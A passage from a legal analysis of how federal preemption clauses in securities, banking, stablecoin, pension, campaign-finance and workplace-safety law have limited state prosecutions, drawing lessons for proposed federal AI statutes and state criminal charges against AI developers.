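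The court accepted part of that reply. A judgment for the state would at least indirectly put conditions on the use of the prospectus, so the express ban covered the case. But the savings clause also covered it, because a state officer was enforcing state law against deceit in the sale of securities. The court reasoned that the state could not sue the funds to make them rewrite their documents, but could sue the distributor to make it reveal its side agreements, even if the funds might then decide to change the prospectus.

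The companies also argued that such a broad savings clause would make the ban pointless. The judges thought the companies' reading would instead make the savings clause pointless, since the companies could not name anything it would still allow. The two sides also disagreed about the presumption against preemption, but the court said the statute's words and history led to the same result with or without it.

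Congress's committee reports support a distinction between punishing false statements in an offering document and dictating what the document must contain. The Senate committee expected states "only to police conduct" and not to resume reviewing prospectuses. The conference report ruled out state requirements on the contents of offering documents, whether before or after their use. The House committee, however, gave the example of a prospectus with fraudulent financial data and accepted that a state judgment might ban its use within the state. The distinction is clear enough for a false statement but much less clear for an omission, because a court that finds a company's silence misleading is in effect requiring it to disclose the missing information in future documents.

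Later that year another panel of the California Court of Appeal decided *People v. Edward D. Jones & Co.* (2007). Edward Jones, a brokerage with at least 450 branches in California, had received about $300 million from seven fund families for promoting their funds. The trial judge dismissed the state's case as an attempt to impose California's view of what a prospectus should contain. The appeals court reversed on simpler grounds than the earlier panel had used. The federal ban applies "except as otherwise provided in this section", and the savings clause is in the same section. The judges concluded that "that which is expressly permitted cannot be implicitly prohibited", even if a fraud case does limit the use of a prospectus. They also refused to confine the clause to traditional fraud, which requires intent to deceive.

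Edward Jones also relied on a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that lists what a broker must tell a customer when completing a trade. The company argued that the rule did not require it to disclose more about the payments. The court pointed to the SEC's own note to the rule, under which following the list does not settle what the general federal antifraud laws require. If federal fraud law could require more than the list, the judges saw no reason why state fraud law could not. A federal AI agency could attach a similar note to its disclosure rules, and a developer could then hardly argue that making the required disclosures protected it from a state fraud charge.

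The reasoning in *Edward Jones* is the stronger of the two. The statute does not distinguish between suing a fund and suing its distributor, and the distinction makes little difference to investors, who need the same information from either. NASAA (2006), the association of state securities regulators, had gone further in its American Funds brief, arguing that California could seek an injunction against the use of fraudulent offering documents. The logic of *Edward Jones* would allow that. Private fraud claims had already survived a similar challenge in *Zuri-Invest AG v. Natwest Finance Inc* (2001), where the federal trial court in Manhattan let an investor pursue state common-law claims despite the 1996 act.

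California won on preemption, but it dropped its suit against American Funds in early 2008, according to InvestmentNews' *Suit against American Funds dropped* (2008).

The objection should be weaker against a felony charge than it was in these civil suits. A prosecutor who has to prove intent to deceive cannot convict a company that made an honest choice about what to disclose, so a guilty verdict adds little to the existing rule against lying. The objection is stronger against the Martin Act's misdemeanour, because a conviction could depend entirely on whether the judge or jury thought a document should have included more.

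Local prosecutors face another difficulty, because the savings clause protects a state's securities commission or an office "performing like functions". New York's attorney general fits that description, but a county district attorney arguably does not. A district attorney would not need the clause to charge someone who lied to investors over the telephone, since none of the three federal bans covers that. But if the lie was in a prospectus, the American Funds ruling suggests that the ban on state limits on offering documents would apply, and the prosecutor would need the savings clause. The prosecutor's best answer is the House committee's report, which disclaimed any intention to alter state fraud law "in any way". An AI statute could avoid the problem by preserving a state's power to prosecute without naming the official who uses it.

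The FRONTIER Act's limit on state disclosure rules would create a similar dispute. If a developer published a safety report that left out a failed test, and a state charged it with defrauding its customers, the developer would argue that the state was using prosecution to add a disclosure duty. The securities clause would answer that argument better than the bill's exemption for general laws, because it protects fraud cases as such and the state wouldn't have to show what kind of law it was using.

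### Two bank presidents

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau, supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. In the late nineteenth century, states prosecuted the presidents of two national banks, and the Supreme Court upheld only one of the convictions.

Charles Cross was president of the State National Bank of Raleigh, North Carolina, and Samuel White was its cashier. A state jury convicted them of forging a promissory note for $6,250, and the court sentenced them to hard labour. They argued that they had forged the note to support false entries in the bank's books and deceive the federal bank examiner, that this was a federal crime only federal courts could try, and that the forgery was an essential part of it.

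In *Cross v. North Carolina* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that forging a note and making a false entry in a national bank's ledger could each happen without the other. The two men could have fooled the examiner with a genuine note that did not belong to the bank, and the forgery was complete before anyone wrote in the ledger. Congress had not tried to stop states from prosecuting the forgery of private notes, and the Court did not decide whether Congress could.

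In 1896, James Easton, president of the First National Bank of Decorah, Iowa, accepted a $100 deposit when he knew the bank was insolvent. Iowa law made this a felony at any bank, and a state court sentenced him to five years' hard labour. Iowa's highest court treated the law as ordinary protection against fraud and said Congress could not have meant to give the officers of national banks the power to cheat their customers.

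The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Easton v. Iowa* (1903). A bank that refuses deposits has in effect closed, so Iowa's law determined when a bank had to close. Federal law left that decision to the Comptroller, who might sensibly let a struggling bank stay open in the hope that its loans would recover. The Court accepted that a state may punish crimes "by general laws applicable to all persons" and may write special crimes for the officers of its own banks. But a state may not apply those special crimes to national banks.

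Iowa's statute covered every bank, broker and person who took deposits, not just national banks. It still was not a general law in the Court's sense, because it applied only to people in the banking business. An AI company could make the same argument against a state that called its AI law general because it treated every developer alike.

*Easton* also shows a limit of asking whether a state would condemn the conduct without the federal scheme. Iowa did condemn the same conduct at its own banks, but it lost because it had punished a decision about the bank's central business that federal law had given to a regulator. A manslaughter charge against a developer for releasing a model that a federal agency had cleared could be challenged on the same ground. A charge of forging a test certificate to win a customer would be much closer to *Cross*.

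The case is old, though, and the Court regarded national banks as instruments of the federal government that Congress had created to serve public purposes. That view does not carry over to AI companies. The Court also cited state decisions that went further in finding preemption than courts would today. In one of them, Michigan's highest court freed a national bank clerk convicted of embezzlement, partly because federal law already punished the offence. After *Kansas v. Garcia*, such an overlap is weak evidence of preemption.

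### The bank regulator's list

Federal regulations still distinguish general crimes from special crimes. The OCC's *Deposit-taking by national banks* lets banks disregard state limits on matters such as checking accounts, disclosure and licensing. It also lists subjects on which state law generally still applies, including contracts, torts, taxation, zoning and "criminal law". A footnote to "criminal law" quotes the closing lines of *Easton* and cites the Iowa statute as an example of a state crime that federal law displaced. The rules of the OCC (2010) carried the same caveat before Congress rewrote the preemption standard that year.

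"Criminal law" on this list therefore does not cover every statute with a prison term. If Congress copied the list into an AI act without the footnote, a state could argue that the phrase also saved AI-specific felonies, and a developer would cite *Easton* in reply. The criminal exception in the 2025 House moratorium would have settled that argument in the states' favor, because it would have saved even an AI equivalent of Iowa's law.

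### Suing a bank and supervising one

In 2005 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, asked several national banks for unpublished lending data to see whether they had broken the state's anti-discrimination law. He made the request "in lieu of subpoena". The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him, citing a provision of the National Bank Act that protects national banks from any "visitorial powers" that federal law does not authorise. Visitation is an old legal term for the right of a king, or the founder of a charity, to inspect an institution and correct its conduct. The OCC's regulation extended the term to cover "prosecuting enforcement actions". Under that regulation, a state could have a valid law against lending discrimination but no means of enforcing it against a national bank.

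In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Ass'n, LLC* (2009), named for Spitzer's successor, Andrew Cuomo, five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that supervision and law enforcement are separate powers. Only federal authorities may supervise a national bank by inspecting its records on demand, but the act allows a state to enforce its valid laws by suing a bank in court. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion criticized the OCC's rule for leaving state laws in place while barring states from enforcing them.

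The majority thought the difference was practical. A supervisor can inspect the books at any time and for any reason, but a state that sues has to file a claim that survives a motion to dismiss, and a judge can limit its demands for documents. So the Court let New York bring lawsuits but kept the injunction against subpoenas that the attorney general could issue on his own authority.

The decision helped prosecutors. The act exempts powers "vested in the courts of justice", and the majority read those words as preserving "normal civil and criminal lawsuits". It contrasted the forbidden subpoenas with a search warrant that a judge approves on probable cause. Even the OCC accepted that states could enforce criminal laws that did not regulate banking. The Court did not discuss grand jury subpoenas, which are probably permissible because a grand jury works under a court's authority. A prosecutor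 who can issue subpoenas without a court would have a weaker argument for using them.

If Congress gave one federal agency exclusive authority over AI systems, states could cite *Cuomo* to argue that the authority covers inspection and supervision but not prosecution. That argument would be harder to make than it was for New York, because a bare exclusive-authority clause would not mention the courts, as the bank statute did, or use a term like "visitorial powers," which had a settled meaning that excluded ordinary lawsuits.

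Even if a state could still prosecute, it might find it harder to investigate. Internal test records would be the main evidence in a case about a model's design, and prosecutors might be unable to demand them without a warrant, a grand jury or a pending case.

Four justices dissented in part because they would have deferred to the OCC's reading of an unclear statute, a kind of deference the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Congress had already endorsed the majority's result in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which cites *Cuomo* and confirms that a state attorney general may sue a national bank in court to enforce any law that applies to it.

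### Dodd-Frank, Cantero and the OCC's new rules

Dodd-Frank also set the test for when federal law displaces a state consumer finance law. It does so if the state law discriminates against national banks, if a separate federal statute overrides it, or if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" the exercise of a national bank's powers. Congress took the interference test from *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), in which the Supreme Court let national banks sell insurance in small towns despite a Florida ban. The act also rules out field preemption.

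For prosecutors, the test matters less than which laws it applies to. The act defines a state consumer finance law as one that "directly and specifically regulates" the terms of a consumer's financial transaction or account, which plainly excludes statutes against theft, forgery and homicide. That wording is close to "specifically regulating", the phrase in section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft that Bullock found in no existing preemption statute. Court decisions about which laws meet the banking definition could therefore help a judge interpret section 121.

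*Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024) concerned a New York law that makes banks pay interest on escrow accounts, where borrowers deposit money for property taxes and insurance. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that federal law displaced this requirement because New York was trying to control a banking power. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling without deciding whether the New York law could stand. It told judges to ask how far a state law interferes with a bank's powers, to compare it with the laws in earlier cases and, as the OCC's *Preemption Determination* (2026) notes, to use "common sense".

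The lower courts have since disagreed about laws of this kind. The First and Ninth Circuits ruled for the states' laws in 2025, but the Second Circuit again ruled against New York's on May 5, 2026.

Ten days later the OCC sided with the banks in two related measures, which took effect in June. The first is a rule that lets banks decide whether to pay interest on escrow accounts, regardless of state law, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). In the second, the OCC concludes that federal law displaces New York's statute and thirteen similar ones, including those of Guam and the U.S. Virgin Islands.

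Ten states sued the OCC in August over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption (Finkelstein 2026, *States sue OCC over mortgage escrow interest pre-emption*). By early October, the Supreme Court had asked the Trump administration whether to hear the escrow cases (Law360, *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*).

The OCC (2026) had acted in the same way in April against an Illinois law on the fees that banks collect from card payments. Critics say the agency is reviving an approach that Congress curtailed after the financial crisis, according to *OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026).

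These disputes concern civil rules about interest and fees, but an AI agency could copy the OCC's method. The OCC wrote a rule declaring that banks have a power and reasoned that state laws restricting that power would then directly conflict with federal law. An AI agency with rulemaking authority might declare that developers may choose their own training methods. A state criminal law against a particular training method would then probably be preempted. A developer charged with manslaughter over its training choices would cite the same rule, and the state would answer that homicide law is the kind of general law that *Easton* left to the states.

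### Stablecoins

Congress adopted a newer version of the same division in the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The act regulates payment stablecoins, digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money, usually a dollar. Only approved companies may issue them in the United States, and those companies must hold at least a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens. Smaller issuers can choose a state regulator. For issuers with federal approval, the act overrides any state requirement for a charter, licence or other permission to do business.

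New York therefore could not prosecute a federally approved issuer for lacking a New York licence. It should still be able to charge one that told customers its reserves were in Treasury bills when it had spent them, because the override concerns permission to operate, not deceit. The act also makes it a federal crime for an issuer's executives to knowingly certify a false monthly report on reserves. Under *Buckman*, a state would do better to base its charge on what the company told its customers than on what it filed with its regulator.

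A state law making it a felony to sell stablecoins while the issuer could not redeem them would be the modern equivalent of Iowa's law on insolvent banks. The federal act has its own rules on reserves and issuer failure, so a federally approved company could make a strong argument against the state law from *Easton*. Prosecutors would be safer with an ordinary theft statute.

In July 2025 the House also passed the CLARITY Act, a wider bill on crypto markets. The House version would extend the 1996 ban on state registration rules to many digital tokens that are not securities. The 1996 savings clause protects state fraud cases "in connection with securities", so lawmakers who extend the ban to other products also need to reword the clause. Otherwise, defendants will argue that states lost their fraud powers along with their registration rules.

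## Pensions and campaign money: clauses that displace any state law

Securities law lists the state rules it displaces, but two other federal statutes about money use much wider wording. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs employers' pension, health and similar plans, supersedes "any and all State laws" that "relate to" such a plan. The Federal Election Campaign Act (FECA), which limits contributions to federal candidates and requires campaigns to disclose their finances, supersedes "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office".

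ERISA's preemption clause does not apply to "any generally applicable criminal law of a State" (29 U.S.C. 1144(b)(4), official text on GovInfo). The AI bills also spare "generally applicable" laws, so the pension cases are the best available evidence of how judges might read those words. FECA has no such exception, and New York's prosecution of Donald Trump tested whether a general state crime could survive without one.

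### Which crimes ERISA spares

The Supreme Court held in 1983 that a state law "relates to" a benefit plan if it has "a connection with or reference to" one, a test that could cover almost any state law. vLex's *Generally Applicable Criminal Law*, a section of an Arizona legal treatise, gives the example of burglars who break into a plan's office and take the cash. Without the exemption for generally applicable criminal laws, they could argue that ERISA barred the state from charging them.

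Congress left little guidance on how much further the exemption goes. Neither the House nor the Senate bill contained it. The committee that reconciled them added it while widening the main clause, and the sponsors barely discussed it afterwards, although one senator spoke of "narrow exceptions". Judges disagreed about what it meant.

Most courts followed Massachusetts's highest court, which said in *Commonwealth v. Federico* (1981) that the exemption seemed to cover criminal laws "intended to apply to conduct generally", such as larceny and embezzlement laws. Under this test, a crime that only employers can commit, such as failing to pay promised benefits, falls outside the exemption.

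A minority view began with a New York trial court's decision in *Sasso v. Vachris* (1982). Under this view, a law is general if it applies throughout the state and "embraces all persons or things in a particular class". A crime that only employers can commit would qualify if it bound every employer in the state.

The federal government criticized the minority test in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Reversal*, filed in the Supreme Court in 1988. It argued that states hardly ever write a crime that covers only part of their territory or only some members of the class it targets, so nearly every state criminal law would pass the test and the exemption would leave the ban with little effect. That criticism seems right, and it fits *Easton v. Iowa*, where a law did not count as general even though it treated everyone in the deposit business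 alike.

Under both tests, a state can prosecute for larceny a trustee who steals from a pension fund, because larceny statutes protect everyone's property. The choice of statute can still decide the case. In 1979 the Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, concluded that a state law against embezzling from employee benefit plans was not general, because it applied only to plans, but that ERISA would not displace an ordinary larceny statute.

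So a state could lose the power to punish a theft by creating a special crime for it. A legislature that creates a felony of "fraud by artificial intelligence" would take the same risk under a federal ban on AI-specific laws. Unless the new crime covers conduct that the old fraud statute does not, it may do little except give defendants a preemption argument.

Private parties have also tried to use the criminal exemption. In a case on the legal research site Midpage, a New York union welfare fund brought a civil suit and argued that the section of state labour law it relied on was a general criminal law. If a federal AI act exempted only criminal statutes from preemption, people suing for damages would have a reason to make similar arguments.

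### Unpaid vacation in Massachusetts

In May 1986 Massachusetts charged Richard Morash, a bank president, with failing to pay two dismissed vice presidents for unused vacation. State law required employers to pay dismissed workers in full on the day they left, including any vacation pay due, and treated a company's president as the employer. Morash faced a fine of up to $3,000, two months in jail, or both. He argued that the bank's vacation policy was an employee benefit plan and that ERISA therefore displaced the charge.

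Massachusetts's highest court agreed in *Commonwealth v. Morash* (1988), in an opinion by Justice O'Connor. It thought a lump sum for unused vacation resembled severance pay, which ERISA covers. It then applied the *Federico* test and held that the exemption did not save the wage law, which punished only employers who failed to pay their employees.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Massachusetts v. Morash* (1989), but only on the first point. Congress had passed ERISA mainly because managers misused money set aside for benefits. An employer that pays for vacation out of its ordinary funds, as it pays wages, creates no such danger, so the bank's policy was not a plan. The Court also noted that nearly every sizeable employer offered paid vacations. Treating those policies as plans would have forced employers to choose between following ERISA's detailed reporting rules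 and ending payments for unused time. State agencies were settling more than 19,000 vacation pay claims a year, and ERISA would have let those workers sue in federal court instead. The Court added that a separate fund to which several employers contributed would be a different matter.

Because the Court found no plan, it said in a footnote that it had "no occasion" to decide whether the wage law was a generally applicable criminal law. *Morash* therefore does not settle what that phrase means, even though the state won. It does show prosecutors the value of arguing first that the federal law does not apply. If a federal AI law covered only model development, a state that charged a clinic over its careless use of a chatbot could say so, and would need the exemption only if that argument failed.

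The federal government had supported Massachusetts on the definition of a plan but opposed it on the exemption. Massachusetts's law was slightly broader than the 1979 embezzlement law because it covered wages as well as benefits. The Justice Department thought the added breadth made no difference, since otherwise states could regulate benefit plans just by adding wages to the same criminal statute. A state that made it a crime to release an untested "AI model or other automated software" would invite the same objection.

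The department's fallback argument is more worrying for prosecutors. The department contended that even a general law would fail if it gave workers a way around ERISA's own remedies. In *Pilot Life v. Dedeaux* (1987) the Supreme Court had held that workers could challenge a denied benefit only through ERISA's civil suits. Congress had also made some breaches of the act crimes, such as wilful failures to report, but not a simple failure to pay. The department's argument was much like the justices' later reasoning about Arizona's crime of working without permission.

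The text gives that argument some support. The exemption makes only "subsection (a)", the express preemption clause, inapplicable to general criminal laws, so a defendant can still argue that the state law conflicts with the rest of the act. The Supreme Court did not rule on the point in *Morash*, and a charge of stealing from a plan would hardly obstruct ERISA's purposes. But an AI bill that copied the exemption would leave defendants the same argument.

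### Carrying the pension test over to AI

The majority test would spare fraud and homicide statutes, but not a crime that applies only to AI developers. It is less clear whether the test would spare statutes that cover one occupation, such as the law against practising medicine without a licence, because they do not fully govern "conduct generally". The Massachusetts court looked for overlap between the subjects of the state and federal laws, stressing that the payments its wage law covered would often come from benefit plans. A law written to stop unqualified people treating patients has no such overlap with a law on AI, so a court should probably spare it even when the defendant runs a chatbot.

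The pension cases also help a state that charges a developer with manslaughter over its training choices. Charging a pension trustee with larceny interferes a good deal in the plan's affairs, but larceny is still a general crime. The developer would answer that the prosecution's real purpose was to regulate training. The Massachusetts court and the Justice Department did consider the state's purpose, but mainly to decide whether the charge "related to" a plan. The exemption's wording gives a defendant little room to raise that purpose again.

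These pension rulings also date from a period when the Supreme Court read "relate to" about as broadly as the words allow. The Court has read the phrase more narrowly since 1995, so a decision from the 1980s may overstate how much state law ERISA displaces today.

Congress had drafted a different kind of exemption in an earlier statute, the 1959 act on the internal affairs of unions. The section, reproduced in Justia's *Effect on State laws* (1994), preserves state power to enforce "general criminal laws" and lists the crimes, including robbery, bribery, embezzlement and murder. Because it provides that nothing in the whole chapter impairs that power, it also answers the implied conflict argument that ERISA's exemption leaves open. But the list omits manslaughter and ordinary fraud, the two charges that matter most for AI.

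### Campaign money and the Trump prosecution

The New York case centred on $130,000 that Trump's lawyer, Michael Cohen, paid to Stormy Daniels, an adult film performer, shortly before the 2016 election. In return, she agreed to stay silent about a sexual encounter she said she had had with Trump. In 2017 Cohen received $420,000 in instalments, which covered the payment, his taxes on it and some other sums, and the Trump Organization recorded the money as legal fees. Manhattan's district attorney charged Trump with 34 counts of falsifying business records, one for each false invoice, ledger entry or cheque.

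Falsifying a business record is normally a misdemeanour in New York, but it becomes a felony if the intent to defraud includes an intent to commit or conceal "another crime". Justice Juan Merchan's *Decision and Order* of February 2024 allowed three of the four other crimes that prosecutors proposed. The first was a breach of FECA's limits on contributions, on the theory that buying Daniels's silence was an illegal gift to the campaign. The second was a state tax offence. The third was a breach of a New York election law that forbids conspiring to promote a candidate "by unlawful means", and the unlawful means included the same breach of FECA. At trial the prosecution relied on the conspiracy, so the felony depended on a state misdemeanour that depended partly on federal law.

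Trump first raised preemption in 2023, when he asked a federal court to take over the case and had to show a plausible federal defence. His removal notice (on DocumentCloud) described the prosecutors' theory as novel and noted that New York had never brought a case like it over a federal election. His later *Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2023, on Just Security) argued that federal election law displaced both the other-crime theories and the prosecutors' account of the fraud, so even the misdemeanours could not stand.

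Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected the defence in his *Order and Opinion Granting Motion to Remand* (2023), which returned the case to the state court. As Above the Law (2023) reports, he held that a general state law survives unless the law, or its application, is "a specific regulation of conduct covered by FECA". He did not think that any element of the crime (a false record, an intent to defraud and an intent to commit or conceal another crime) regulated campaign finance, and he found "no colorable basis" for Trump's argument.

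Merchan followed him the next year. He ruled that the election conspiracy law was outside the three categories of state law that FECA preempts. A Federal Election Commission rule describes these as the registration of political committees, the disclosure of campaign money, and limits on contributions and spending. FECA leaves states free to punish voter fraud and ballot theft, and he treated the conspiracy law the same way. He also held that a federal offence could serve as "another crime". Prosecutors had cited an earlier New York trial in which the judge told jurors they could consider federal tax evasion.

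The rulings are convincing about the records law, which applies to any business. Law360's *Why Preemption Args Wouldnt Stall Trump Hush Money Case* reached the same view but argued that FECA might preempt part of the case as prosecutors had built it, the federal contribution theory. Contribution limits are one of the three preempted categories, and a jury deciding whether a payment broke them is arguably applying federal campaign law. Merchan's comparison with ballot theft does not answer this point. Hellerstein also relied on a "strong presumption against pre-emption", which is doubtful after *Franklin* because FECA has an express preemption clause.

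*Legal Errors in the New York Prosecution of President Trump* (2024), from the conservative legal group America First Legal, goes much further and claims that federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over federal campaign finance. That overstates the law. FECA gives the Federal Election Commission exclusive jurisdiction over civil enforcement, but it does not bar a state jury from deciding whether a defendant meant to hide a federal crime. New York also did not need its own reading of the contribution limits, since Cohen had pleaded guilty in federal court to breaking them with these payments.

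A jury convicted Trump on all counts in May 2024, but he received no punishment. His lawyers repeated the preemption argument in their written appeal of October 2025 (Associated Press, 2025). Five state appeal judges heard the case on November 5, 2026. Trump's lawyer, Robert Giuffra, called the use of federal election law "the most obvious ground for reversal" (Associated Press, *Trump's lawyers appear before appeals court as he fights hush money conviction*, 2026). Justice Troy Webber asked whether the prosecutors relied on FECA to prove the records charge. Steven Wu, for the district attorney, replied "only partially" and said FECA mattered only for showing that the false records were meant to hide the conspiracy.

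The judges noted that the jury could also have considered false bank statements and tax avoidance (Fisher, 2026, *NY appeals court hears arguments from Long Island attorney in Trump hush money case*). Those alternatives may not save the verdict if the federal theory fails. Merchan told the jurors that they did not need to agree on which unlawful means the conspirators used, so nobody can tell whether they relied on FECA. The appeals court would have to decide whether the error could have affected the result.

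On November 23 a federal appeals court revived Trump's attempt, now based mainly on presidential immunity, to move the case to federal court. The court found that Hellerstein, who died in October, had made two procedural errors in his latest refusal, and it asked that "no further proceedings occur in the state courts" for now, as ABC News reported in *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026). Another federal judge must rule promptly on the request. The state judges, who have not yet ruled, may have to wait indefinitely, according to the Associated Press' *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path to erasing hush money conviction* (2026). The order did not address preemption, so Hellerstein's and Merchan's rulings on it still stand.

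A prosecution over AI harms could easily have the same weakness. Suppose a developer's managers falsify internal safety tests, and a New York prosecutor wants a felony conviction. If the other crime is a breach of a federal AI act's reporting rules, the company can argue that the state is enforcing that act. If the prosecutor instead uses a state-law scheme to defraud customers as the other crime, the same false records support the felony, and the jury never has to interpret the federal act.

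## Workplace deaths and online platforms: two comparisons outside finance

Most of the financial cases concerned deceit, but many AI harms are injuries, deaths or unlawful content. Defendants in state prosecutions for these kinds of harm have relied on two federal laws. Employers have argued that the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 stops states from prosecuting them when workers are hurt or killed, but the highest courts of four states rejected the argument between 1989 and 1991. Website operators have argued that Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects them from state charges over what their users post, and they have often won.

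### Employers charged over injured and dead workers

Under the 1970 act, the Secretary of Labor sets workplace safety standards through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Section 18 lets states regulate any issue that no federal standard covers. Where a federal standard exists, a state that wants its own must submit a plan for federal approval. When these cases arose, an employer whose wilful breach of a standard killed a worker faced at most six months in prison under the act for a first offence. The act set no criminal penalty for a breach that only injured someone.

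Chicago Magnet Wire coated wire with chemical compounds. Illinois charged the company and five of its officers and managers with aggravated battery and reckless conduct. It also charged the five individuals with conspiracy. The state alleged that they had exposed 42 employees to "poisonous and stupifying substances" without adequate ventilation, safety equipment or instructions. The trial judge dismissed the charges because federal standards governed the same conduct and Illinois had no approved plan. An appeals court agreed, but the Illinois Supreme Court reversed in *People v. Chicago Magnet Wire Corp.* (1989).

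The company argued that because criminal law deters, a conviction sets the level of care for every employer, just as a safety standard does. An AI developer would make the same argument against a manslaughter charge over its training choices. The court accepted that a prosecution might have this effect but thought it incidental. Criminal law also exists to punish, and prosecutors had to prove that the defendants knew of the danger or consciously ignored it, whereas an employer can breach most federal standards without any such knowledge. Section 18 also refers only to state "standards", and a battery statute does not prescribe how to run a factory. Roundup's maker succeeded with a similar argument because the pesticide statute displaces "requirements", a broader term than "standards".

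The Michigan case began in January 1985, when William Hatherill died of carbon monoxide poisoning while working in a company van. Prosecutors blamed the van's worn exhaust system and charged Patrick Hegedus, a supervisor, with involuntary manslaughter. A circuit judge threw out the charge, mainly because he thought Hegedus had no legal duty to inspect the van or take it off the road. The state's appeals court raised preemption on its own initiative and held that the federal limits on carbon monoxide barred the prosecution.

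In *People v. Hegedus* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously reversed the preemption ruling. The justices reasoned that a safety standard prescribes practices before anyone is hurt, while manslaughter law responds to a death. They also pointed out that if an employer's criminal negligence caused an explosion that killed both workers and passers-by, preemption would let the state prosecute the employer for manslaughter over the passers-by but not over the workers.

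The worst of these cases involved the Pymm brothers' thermometer factory in Brooklyn. OSHA had twice cited the company over mercury contamination on its main production floor. In 1985 the agency learned that the company was also recovering mercury from broken thermometers in an almost unventilated basement, which the owners had left out of earlier inspections. William Pymm at first denied that the operation existed. Mercury vapour there was almost five times the federal limit, and one worker, Vidal Rodriguez, suffered brain damage. New York charged the brothers and two of their companies with assault, reckless endangerment, conspiracy and falsifying business records. Manhattan prosecutors later used the last of these charges, a felony, against Trump.

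A jury convicted them on every count. The trial judge set the verdict aside, ruling that federal law preempted the prosecution and that there was too little evidence of conspiracy and reckless endangerment. An intermediate court reinstated the verdict, and the New York Court of Appeals affirmed in *People v. Pymm* (1990). The court relied heavily on how little the federal act punished. If the act were the only source of criminal penalties, it reasoned, an employer who wilfully crippled a worker would face none, which could hardly be the aim of a law meant to protect workers.

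In Texas, two employees of Sabine Consolidated died in September 1985 when the walls of a trench collapsed on them. The company and its president, Joseph Tantillo, pleaded no contest to criminally negligent homicide. The court fined the company $10,000 and Tantillo $2,000, and gave him a suspended 180-day sentence. An appeals court ordered acquittals, reasoning that the prosecution in effect set local standards for trenches when OSHA already had its own. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, in *Sabine Consolidated, Inc. v. State* (1991), reversed that decision over one dissent. It held that the purpose of a homicide law is to punish a wrongful death wherever it happens, and that any effect on workplace safety is incidental.

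### What the savings clause contributed

All four courts relied on the act's savings clause, section 4(b)(4), which preserves employers' duties and liabilities under "any law" on work-related injuries, illnesses and deaths. The clause does not mention crime. Hegedus pointed out that the federal pension statute, passed four years later, names "any generally applicable criminal law", so Congress knew how to save state criminal law when it wanted to. The Michigan Supreme Court saw some merit in the objection, because Congress had probably never thought about criminal law when it passed the act. But a manslaughter statute imposes liability for a death, and "any law" is broad enough to include it, especially given the presumption against preemption.

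Through the clause, Congress had plainly let injured workers bring some claims under state law, and a large damages award pushes an employer towards safer methods much as a conviction does. The Illinois and Texas judges thought it implausible that Congress would tolerate that pressure from civil suits but not from prosecutions.

An AI statute might not help states as much. The four courts saw the federal act as a minimum that states could build on, partly because its penalties were so light. The FRONTIER Act's penalties are much heavier, so a developer could argue that Congress had already chosen a complete set of sanctions. The state would answer that the bill punishes disobedience to regulators but has no offence of killing somebody, a gap much like the one the New York court noticed.

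The federal government's position also helped. In a 1988 letter, the Justice Department told a House committee that the act did not preempt "criminal laws of general application, such as murder, manslaughter, and assault". The Illinois court quoted the letter but accepted that it was not binding. If a state prosecuted an AI company today, the Justice Department might take the opposite view, although under *Kansas v. Garcia* that view alone would not displace state law.

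*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984) goes further and is probably the states' best precedent against an exclusive-authority clause in a case about a death or injury. The Supreme Court had already held that federal law barred states from regulating nuclear safety. It still held that an Oklahoma jury could award punitive damages over radiation exposure, even though such damages punish and deter. The Court acknowledged the tension but found that Congress had assumed state remedies would remain available when it passed a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. A state could argue that if punitive damages can survive exclusive federal control over safety, a manslaughter conviction can too. That argument would be weaker if Congress passed an AI clause on its own, because there might be no comparable evidence of what it assumed about state remedies.

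### Gade and laws of general applicability

The U.S. Supreme Court never reviewed these convictions on preemption grounds, but a year after the Texas ruling it decided how much state safety regulation the 1970 act displaces. Illinois had required licences, with training and examinations, for certain workers at hazardous waste sites, to protect both workers and the public. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), five justices held that federal law preempted the licensing rules to the extent that they set training standards for workers. A state law counts as a workplace standard if it "directly, substantially, and specifically regulates occupational safety and health", even if it has another purpose.

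The Court added that laws of general applicability, such as traffic and fire safety laws, would generally survive if they do not conflict with federal standards and "regulate the conduct of workers and nonworkers alike". Four of the five justices in the majority found preemption in the purposes of the act. The fifth, Anthony Kennedy, found it in the words of section 18 but agreed with them about general laws, according to the opinions on FindLaw. The Court's remark about general laws was not necessary to the decision and did not mention crime, but it fits homicide and assault statutes easily because they protect everybody.

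*Gade* weakens some of the reasoning in the state cases without undermining their results. The Michigan justices had borrowed a test that exempted from preemption any state law with a "legitimate and substantial purpose" besides worker safety, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach. Four of its justices also thought Congress wanted employers to face only one set of safety regulations, which is hard to reconcile with the state courts' view that uniformity did not matter much. Prosecutors today should therefore rely on the generality of the offence and on the savings clause.

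The *Gade* test matters for AI because it includes the word "specifically". Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft would void state laws "specifically regulating" model development, and a judge interpreting that phrase could turn to the Supreme Court's similar wording in *Gade*. Under that test, an Illinois-style licence for AI engineers would fail even if the state said it was protecting the public, but a manslaughter statute would survive because it applies to everyone, including developers.

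### Where the duty of care comes from

Many workplace deaths result from something the employer failed to do, and a failure to act is a crime only if the defendant had a legal duty to act. Many AI cases will likewise accuse a company of failing to test its model, fix it or warn anyone, so the outcome can depend on the source of the duty.

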